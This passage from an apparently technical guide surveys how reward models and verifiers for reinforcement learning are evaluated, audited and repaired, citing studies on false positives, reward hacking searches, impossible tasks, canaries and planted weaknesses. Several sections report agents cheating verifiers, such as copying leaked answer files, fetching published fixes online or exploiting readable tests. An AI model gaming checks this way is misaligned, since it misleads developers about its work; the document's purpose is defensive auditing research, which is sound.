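Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model's accuracy should predict the results of best-of-n selection better than the results of training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found this in practice in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

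The researchers used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The benchmark score correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had an average score of 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
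| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five not matched to the policy | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identified the three bad reward models, which had been trained on reversed preferences. Among the nine that matched the policy's base model and kinds of training prompts, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to training results. The other five differed in base model or kinds of prompts. They included the three highest scorers on the benchmark, but all five produced worse policies than any of the matched models. With the three bad models excluded, benchmark scores correlate at 0.65 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with training results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring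 reward model's recipe to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the published model as it is.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also treats all ranking errors as equally bad, but some do no harm in training and others even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on a simplified model of training. Its rule resembles the one from the *Beam Model Technical Report*: each output's log-weight changes at the rate

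probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

This holds when the model learns about each output separately, with no carry-over to similar ones. An output becomes more likely only if its reward is above average.

- **Harmful errors** give a bad output too high a reward. If it gets more than the best output does, training may settle on it. A middling reward can also do harm, because a common bad output with an above-average reward may attract the policy and delay it there.
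- **Benign errors** have almost no effect. One kind gives an output the wrong reward, but one still below the policy's average, so the output doesn't spread (unless it was the best output). Another concerns outputs that the policy almost never produces.
- **Beneficial errors** give a mediocre output too low a reward. If it is much more common than the best output, an accurate reward draws the policy towards it first, and escaping can take arbitrarily long. A low reward avoids the detour.

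The second kind of benign error is safe only for a limited amount of training. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare exploit that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one.

Shang and colleagues used these categories to define harm-aware accuracy. Like ordinary accuracy, it counts an example as correct if the preferred output gets the highest reward. It also does not count a wrong order as an error if every worse output in the example gets less than the policy's average reward, estimated from ten samples per prompt. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true goal. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the gain in true reward, calculated from their published results.

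| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped for the two Llama models and made little or no difference for the others. Even the best correlation is too weak to choose a reward model with confidence. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, sixth of the 13. It produced the largest gain for OLMo but made Llama-3.2-1B so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the trained model to the original less than 1% of the time. Its harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was 85.0%, in the middle of the range, so a developer would not have foreseen the failure from either measure.

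Accuracy on the training prompts also predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. A developer should therefore test the reward on those prompts, with outputs from the policy that will be trained.

The same theory applies to partial credit, such as a reward for the share of unit tests passed. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both led it to learn both in about half the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on it following both by chance often enough early on. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

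### Lessons from the study of evaluation metrics

Researchers have tested automatic metrics for translation and summarisation for decades, but builders of reward models seldom use this work. Gehrmann's *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the two fields. He also tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a difficult benchmark for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. In another test, a metric trained to judge whether summaries were faithful to their source beat every general-purpose language model he tried. A developer whose task already has a specialised metric should include it when comparing reward functions.

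Metric researchers also distinguish between ranking whole systems and ranking individual outputs. A metric can put ten translation systems in the right order while making many mistakes on single sentences, because the mistakes average out. Training uses the reward for each output, so the developer needs to check how well the reward ranks individual outputs. Another standard check is calibration, which tests whether a larger gap in score corresponds to a larger gap in quality. Gehrmann criticises reward-model benchmarks for neglecting calibration, but RewardBench 2 tests something similar in its sixth domain, where questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. A good reward should leave a larger score gap between right and wrong answers than among the right answers.

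Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is accurate. In the summary test, two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters, yet both models did worse than the specialised metric. The models probably relied on the same features of the text. Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but keep their scores separate, so that a metric used as a reward is not also used to measure success.

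### Comparing whole reward functions

Developers often test a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can hide errors. Suppose users prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still chooses A, and the error shows only when A is unavailable and the agent picks C. If a trusted reference reward exists, as it does for some benchmarks, the developer can compare the two functions directly.

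Their measure, EPIC, ignores differences that never change which policy is best. These are multiplying every reward by a positive number, adding a constant, and potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a coding agent, Φ might be the number of tests that currently pass. The agent then gains a point when a test starts to pass and loses it if the test breaks again. Over a long run these amounts cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. If the task ends, the cancellation is complete only if Φ is zero in every final state.

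EPIC first removes any shaping from both rewards by subtracting averages over states and actions. It then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. When the rewards score only complete outputs, the calculation amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward from its scores, then correlating the adjusted scores from the two reward functions.

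A small distance limits the regret, which here is the true reward lost by using the policy that is best for the proxy. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K must be large enough that the best policies for the two rewards never take any step more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ). With a size term of 1 and a K of 10, the bound is below this maximum only if the distance is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9997.

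The guarantee also fails if the coverage distribution misses the outputs that training will find. In the earlier example where one output in 1,000 gets 10 undeserved points, the distance from the true goal is 0.16, but a sample without an inflated output gives zero. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that if the distribution covers more unusual steps, EPIC evaluates a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

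A large EPIC distance does not prove that a reward is bad, because the two functions may disagree only about situations that never arise. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that take the environment into account and ignore changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. *STARC* proves that EPIC gives no such upper limit. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues, whose bound depends on K and the size of the reward instead of that gap.

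When there is no reference reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest group that agrees. However, rewards can agree because they share the same errors, a risk that Gehrmann's two reasoning models illustrate. Shang and colleagues add that neither distance reflects how training proceeds. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the distance at zero but slows plain policy-gradient training a thousandfold unless the developer adjusts the learning rate.

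### A less accurate reward that teaches better

A small calculation with Shang and colleagues' update rule shows how these measures can all fail to identify which reward function trains a policy better. In this example, the policy writes a full fix for a bug 5% of the time, a partial fix 47.5% of the time and a useless patch 47.5% of the time. The true values of these outcomes are 1, 0.8 and 0. One reward function matches these values exactly, and the other gives 0 for a partial fix. Training takes small steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

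| | Exact reward | Full fixes only |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for full, partial and no fix | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| EPIC distance from the true goal | 0 | 0.58 |
| Full fixes after 100 steps | 4% | 14% |
| Mean true quality after 100 steps | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full fixes after 250 steps | 3% | 89% |
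| Mean true quality after 250 steps | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The second reward does not rank partial fixes above useless patches, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this error, because a useless patch gets less than the policy's average reward. The exact reward does better at first because it replaces useless patches with partial fixes. But partial fixes then displace full ones, and the policy would need more than 2,000 steps to write full fixes half the time, compared with about 170 with the second reward.

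This advantage depends on the starting policy. If only 0.5% of its outputs were full fixes, the second reward would need about 1,400 steps to reach the same point, and a developer limited to 250 steps would do better with the exact reward.

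## Finding false positives before the agent does

A reward function may rank a fixed set of outputs correctly and still accept wrong outputs outside that set. Before training, a developer should also test the verifier on the agent's own outputs. The agent attempts the training tasks, the verifier scores the results, and a trusted checker, such as a stricter test suite or a careful reader, looks for wrong outputs among the passes. Checking a random sample of the passes reveals the common false positives, but finding the rare ones takes a deliberate search.

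### How many outputs to check

If the verifier rejects all n wrong outputs in an audit, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A verifier with false positive rate r would reject all n with probability (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. An audit of 1,000 wrong outputs that finds no false positives therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

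Even such a low rate can produce many undeserved rewards over a training run. A run of 500 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, produces 128,000 in total. If 80% of them are wrong, a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.3% rewards about 300 wrong outputs. The table compares how a single exploit would show up in an audit and in a training run.

| How often the agent produces the exploit | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance | Expected number in 128,000 rollouts |
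|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 1,280 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 128 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that the frequency stays constant. In practice, the first few rewards would make the exploit more common.

These figures also assume that the outputs are independent, but outputs from the same task are not. Suppose one task in 50 has a faulty test suite. An audit of 1,000 outputs, 50 from each of 20 tasks, has a 67% chance of including no faulty suites. Taking one output from each of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly reveal the problem if the faulty suites accept half of all wrong outputs.

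Developers can learn more from a sample through statistical extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a modest number of queries, then uses the upper tail of those estimates to forecast the risk over far more queries than anyone could test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 queries. Estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. Both methods assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones and that the model stays the same. Training changes the model, so a developer also needs to search for outputs that the current policy rarely produces.

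### Where weak tests leak reward

A small random sample can still show which tasks need attention. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a pre-registered experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with GRPO, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests. All ten runs lasted 400 steps and were otherwise the same.

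Before training, Zhang drew 16 samples per problem from the starting model and measured what share of the passing programs failed the extra tests. This share predicted on which problems training would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 problems that this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. In two other model families, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

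The weak tests gave a training reward 8.37 points higher than the extra tests did, but made almost no difference to what the model learned. Both groups of runs improved on held-out problems, and the runs with the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead (95% upper limit: 0.75 points). The share of false positives among rewarded rollouts did not grow during training. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with the other two model families, although the check on one of them could easily have missed a modest increase.

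A likely reason is that a wrong program rewarded on one problem, unlike a trigger word, gets no reward on the next. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the weak tests only failed to reject them. The experiment covers small models, short problems and short runs, so it does not show that natural false positives are harmless for agents.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed only 48% as wrong. The rest included correct programs that the extra tests rejected, programs that failed on invalid test inputs, and programs that timed out. Earlier rounds of the review had put the share at 69% and then 60%, before the reviewer found more faults in the extra tests. A developer who counts every disagreement between two test suites as a false positive may therefore overestimate the number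 of false positives by a factor of two.

Zhang calculates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those repairs belong in the extra tests. The audit of 16 samples missed many suites that pass only a few wrong programs, and training rollouts revealed false positives on 74 problems it had classed as clean. These problems typically had 14 passing samples. With that many, a suite looks clean 49% of the time even if 5% of the programs it passes are wrong. If only four samples pass and none is a false positive, the 95% interval for the share of passing programs that are wrong extends to 60%.

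### Asking a model to search

In a deliberate search, the developer instructs a capable model to pass the tests without solving the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave the model the problem report, the tests and part of the reference fix, which was labelled as the answer it must not give. The model proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan ran the most promising ones against the tests and compared each passing patch with the reference fix, both as text and by running the two on 6 to 12 inputs.

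Comparing passing patches with the reference fix was essential. Claude Sonnet 4's patches passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, and the first version of the audit, published in June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6%. But on three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself, so the corrected rate is 22.4%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched without seeing the reference, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches that passed were the correct fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one.

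| Searching model | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the reference | Difference shows on a case in the problem report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on cases outside the report may be a valid alternative. The 49 tasks come from two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark. Rajan could also test 16 of the training tasks in R2E-Gym, and found that between two and four accepted a wrong patch.

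A larger audit covered tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a terminal. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. A judge model found that they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), even though they could not see the verifier's code. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts on 49 tasks by hand and found no mistakes. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, later reported 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers count the same 3,632 successful runs, so the difference probably comes from how they treat tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

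These rates depend heavily on the searcher and the information available to it. Zeng and colleagues had three models each attempt 102 terminal tasks three times, and counted the tasks on which at least one attempt cheated the verifier.

| Searching model | Without the verifier's code | With the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% |

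The weakest searcher succeeded more often with the code than the strongest searcher did without it. A developer can therefore partly make up for a weak searcher by giving it more information than the agent will have. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, 49 attempts without the code all missed a fault that a searcher with the code found twice.

A search can find wrong outputs that a verifier would accept, but agents may rarely produce them. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's searcher found wrong patches that passed on 9 of the 112 tasks (8%). Among 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to the benchmark's leaderboard, model reviewers confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the data used to train an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. When run, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the problem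 report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. These are minimum counts, and no person reviewed the cases.

Corrupting correct answers reveals other faults in verifiers. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in 780 known ways, such as rescaling them or adding noise, and submitted them to the verifiers. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. The models that searched for shortcuts had exploited none of these five faults, since they weren't looking for tolerances that were too wide.

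### Checking the repairs

A model can also write the missing tests, but most of those in Rajan's audit were defective. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour. If these tests were used as rewards, they would penalise correct work.

The June version of the audit reported that this procedure had repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60, but that count relied on a judge model's opinion. Three of the tasks had never accepted a wrong patch. Rajan ran the new tests against the known wrong patches and found that only 2 of the other 8 tasks had been repaired. Because of a program error, 19 of the 20 patches given to the test writer also differed from the ones Rajan had verified. A run without that error did no better. The judge rated 7 of the 8 tasks as repaired,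 but execution confirmed only one.

A repair test should pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch, and the developer can check both by running the test. Rajan later applied this rule to 324 wrong solutions in the open agent's training data and obtained a working test for 290 of them.

Even a test that meets this rule may reject other correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues therefore use three models in a loop. One searches for a way past the verifier, another repairs the fault, and a third attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a repair only if the honest attempt passes. When they replaced the honest solver with a single reference solution to save money, some repairs blocked a legitimate programming technique that the reference did not use. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's honest success rate on repaired tasks was 91.2% when the loop reviewed each repair, replayed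 earlier solutions and asked for a new solution, but 71.2% without these safeguards.

Searching again after each repair also matters, because closing one gap often exposes another. Zeng and colleagues compared 15 rounds of search and repair with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance. With access to the verifier's code, Claude Opus 5 got past the verifier in 63.1% of attempts after the repeated rounds and 83.3% after the single repair. Without the code, the rates were 12.1% and 24.5%, respectively. The repaired verifiers are much stronger than the originals, but a capable model can still find ways past many of them.

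### What a large training run uncovered

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov et al., 2026) describes an audit that continued throughout a training run. The developers trained teams of agents, all using the same 120-billion-parameter model, in 147 environments (tasks with their tools, files and verifiers). They had audited the environments before training, but the agents uncovered many more faults. By the end, the developers had merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table gives the number of repositories with each main class of defect, and one repository can appear in several rows.

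| Class of defect | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback reveals part of the answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes and resource limits end an attempt early | 49 |
| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 |
| Safeguards block honest work, or the agent cannot see its results | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| Existing software does work that the agent should do itself | 15 |
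| The agent can recover the solution from its surroundings, or alter what the verifier reads | 14 |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| The submission stores answers to the public test cases | 2 |

Several of these defects also produce false negatives. When the environment reports a crash as a score of zero, the agent learns that its work was bad. If long or ambitious attempts crash more often, the agent learns to avoid them.

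Every one to three days, the developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. They looked for events that should be impossible, such as two final scores for one attempt, and for actions associated with known faults. They also checked the distribution of scores. In an environment where agents had to write an interpreter, 53 of 225 attempts received exactly the same score, because a program that reported an error for every input scored 75% as high as the best honest attempt. Finally, they reconstructed the three highest-scoring submissions in each environment to see what they did. Examining the top scorers finds inflated outputs far more efficiently than reading submissions at random.

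Without running an agent, a developer can find trivial answers that score well by submitting empty, constant and random answers to each verifier. Random answers can expose flaws that constant answers miss. In one environment, agents sorted cases into valid and invalid, and the score was the product of their success rates on the two kinds. A constant answer scored zero, but random guessing scored about a quarter of the maximum. In simulation, random guessing scored eight times as much as a partly complete honest solution. Zarov and colleagues replaced several such formulas with Youden's index, under which constant and random answers both score zero on average.

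When the developers closed one source of answers, the agents often found another. In one environment, after the developers removed later versions of the code from the project history, agents obtained the published fix over the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Developers need to audit the environment again after each change to check whether the agents have stopped obtaining the answer or are getting it elsewhere.

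### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

If a task has no legitimate solution, every pass is a false positive, so cheating can be detected without reading the output. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions may imply that a function should return 2 while the altered test requires 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions where the two conflict.

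The altered task must really be impossible. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers ran the reference fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discarded any task that either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed value and 3.4% of those with an added contradictory test. The other source, LiveCodeBench, had no reference solutions to check against.

In these 2025 experiments, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value but 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, a prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests lowered its pass rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of the passes under it may reflect conflicting instructions more than a tendency to cheat. The rate of cheating on impossible tasks also cannot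 be applied to ordinary tasks, where an agent can succeed honestly.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found the same method by accident. One of 47 cases in a contract-review evaluation had a faulty reference answer, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible review would do that, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. The agents had found earlier result files that contained the reference answers. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. Five other evaluations had the same leak. Across all six, the affected runs had reported 100%, but the true scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

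Wahi now plants one such case, called a canary, in each evaluation. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone uses the result. This works well when an agent copies every answer, but an agent that copies only a tenth of them has a 90% chance of avoiding a single canary. Five canaries would catch it 41% of the time. Canaries mainly detect leaked answers, so an agent that fails every canary may still be earning false positives on ordinary tasks. A test suite that accepts careless work on those tasks may still reject the absurd answer required by a canary.

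The method also works for rewards based on rubrics (written lists of grading criteria). *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the request pushes the model towards a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Under a good rubric, an honest answer that says so should score higher than a confident one written to exploit the rubric. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, rubrics written by even the best model failed 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed the known limits of the evidence never failed. The benchmark includes 48 answerable tasks as controls to guard against rubrics that simply reward refusing to answer.

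### Environments with planted weaknesses

A developer can also plant a known weakness in an ordinary, solvable task and record automatically whether the agent uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added such weaknesses to 21 text-based games. The weaknesses included an exposed solution, a flaw in the game's rules, and access to an opponent's instructions. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, a program could detect its use without a judge model.

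Across 12 models, the average exploit rate was 17.2%, but results for one weakness did not predict results for another. GPT-5.4 never opened the exposed solutions, yet exploited flawed rules in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 read an opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tried to alter them in only 5.7%. An audit that tests only one kind of weakness could rank the models in the wrong order. The exploit rate includes runs in which the agent opened the solution file but didn't use it.

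Harder games generally led to more exploitation. Explicitly forbidding it reduced it but did not eliminate it. When agents kept their memory across ten consecutive games, they often played several before first using the weakness, and then almost always used it again. An audit made up of short, easy tasks would miss this behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks with two kinds of planted weakness: exposed solutions and readable tests.

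Planting faults can show how thorough a search is, although it cannot reveal faults that nobody thought of. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults, and a searching model finds 12 of them along with 30 that were already there. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the search catches about 60% of faults, so about 20 of the original ones remain. Planted faults are probably easier to find, in which case more than 20 remain.

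### How long an audit stays valid

A false positive rate can rise during training even if the agent learns no exploit. Suppose 99% of a new agent's wrong patches are crude failures, which the tests always reject, and 1% are near misses, which the tests accept 30% of the time. The false positive rate is then 0.3%, and an audit of 1,000 wrong patches has a 5% chance of finding no false positives. As the agent improves, it produces fewer crude failures. Once near misses make up 60% of its wrong patches, the false positive rate is 18%.

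A developer can partly anticipate this by auditing outputs from a stronger model than the one about to be trained, and by running the deliberate search with the strongest model available. Rajan recommends naming the searching model and reporting repeated runs. In three runs with the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found faults in 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, but the runs together found faults in 35, so a single run can miss faults even when the rate is stable. The developer should repeat the random sample with outputs from later versions of the agent, alongside the checks that run during training. They should also repeat the search whenever the verifier changes or a stronger searcher becomes available.

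## Repairing the reward and limiting what training can do with its errors

A developer whose audit has found faults should first repair them at the source, by fixing test suites, correcting answer keys and closing leaks. Some errors will remain because nobody knows how to remove them or removing them costs too much. The right remedy for these depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind, and had not shown that any of them handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

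| Error | Remedy | Tested on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a known rate | Correct the gradient | Randomly flipped verdicts, reward models | Fails on wrong answer keys |
| Wrong answers in the key | Check and correct the key | Mathematics, database queries | Takes skilled labour |
| Right answers rejected for their format | Send rejections to a second verifier | Mathematics | The second verifier has false positives too |
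| A judge that accepts certain empty replies | Retrain the judge on them | Mathematics | New replies still fool it |
| Mistakes peculiar to one evaluator | Average several evaluators | Learned reward models and judges | Shared mistakes remain |
| Exploits that a stronger checker can catch | Use that checker on some outputs | Arithmetic, short coding tasks | The stronger checker must be reliable |

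A better verifier does not always produce a much better policy. In the study mentioned earlier, using a small second model to restore wrongly rejected answers gained less than 3 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Gupta and Joshi also cite a far more accurate checker that gained only 0.8 points. Retraining a judge can help more when the policy would otherwise exploit it. After researchers retrained one judge on the empty replies that fooled it, its false positives fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. A fresh search still found replies that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

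### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and the developer knows their rates, a formula can recover the correct reward on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected reward = (r − false positive rate) / J

The earlier verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. A backward correction changes the reward for a pass to 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and the reward for a failure to −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A right output then receives 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier. Individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks, because the formula divides by J.

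*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate, f. It weights each pass by f and each failure by f − 1. With the same verifier, f is 0.1, so a right output averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6. Training therefore pushes only against wrong outputs, whatever the false positive rate, as long as J is positive. To estimate f during training, the method sends about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model that checks for mistakes.

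GRPO cancels both corrections if the developer applies them before it normalises the rewards. Normalisation subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant added to the rewards or multiplied by them. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. The second option restores the weight of hard tasks, where noise removes the largest share of the signal.

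Without the division, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The direction of the average update stays the same, because random errors only shorten that update. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change of learning rate. With J at 0.7, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on school mathematics from 59.8% to 71.0%, although correct rewards gave only 65.7%. Removing noise cannot by itself explain a better result than training without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but larger steps could also explain the gain. A comparison with uncorrected runs at several learning rates would help to separate the two explanations.

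With real reward models, whose error rates the researchers had to estimate, the correction raised scores by 0.1 to 6.7 points. Some of this gain may be due to chance. In the same experiments, one variant applied the formula and then GRPO's usual normalisation, which makes it algebraically identical to ordinary GRPO, yet it scored 3.7 points lower than ordinary GRPO in one comparison.

Estimating the rates also takes labelled data. The researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and inserted mistakes into half of the answers. For a sample of that size, their theorem guarantees an estimate of J within about 0.11 of the true value. If the policy's own mistakes are harder to detect than the inserted ones, the estimate will be too optimistic.

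### Why the corrections fail on a wrong answer key

Both corrections assume that the verifier is equally likely to reject any right answer and equally likely to accept any wrong one. A faulty answer key breaks this assumption. Suppose that for 20% of questions the key lists the model's most common mistake, which makes up 60% of its wrong answers to those questions. There, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.6. If the model succeeds equally often on all questions, the overall false negative rate is 20%, the overall false positive rate is 12%, and J is 0.68. The backward correction then multiplies every advantage by 1.47, including the ones that reinforce the mistake. Using separate rates for each question would reverse the sign of the advantages on questions with a wrong key, but a developer who knew those rates could simply correct the key.

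In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. When half of the answer key was wrong, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points lower than training on a clean key. Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction failed even when it was given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang attribute the failure to a confirmation loop in which the model easily earns rewards by repeating answers it already tends to give and explores less.

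Arbitrary wrong answers were no safer. When every entry in the answer key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Although the model would rarely match such a key, the few matches still affect training, because each is usually the only pass in its group and GRPO gives a sole pass a very large advantage.

Correcting the answer key did work. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples in which a model turns a question into a database query. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they changed 372 of the answers. Models trained on the original answers were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

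### What several evaluators can and cannot fix

When a reward comes from judges or learned reward models, a developer can average several of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each evaluator's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own. If m evaluators each have error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

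variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/m + (1 − 1/m) × ρ)

Suppose two evaluators each have an error variance of 100, and their errors have a covariance of 60, so ρ is 0.6. The average of their scores has an error variance of (100 + 100 + 2 × 60)/4 = 80. The shared part of the error contributes 60 of this, and the individual parts contribute 40/2 = 20. Adding more such evaluators reduces the 20 but leaves the 60 unchanged.

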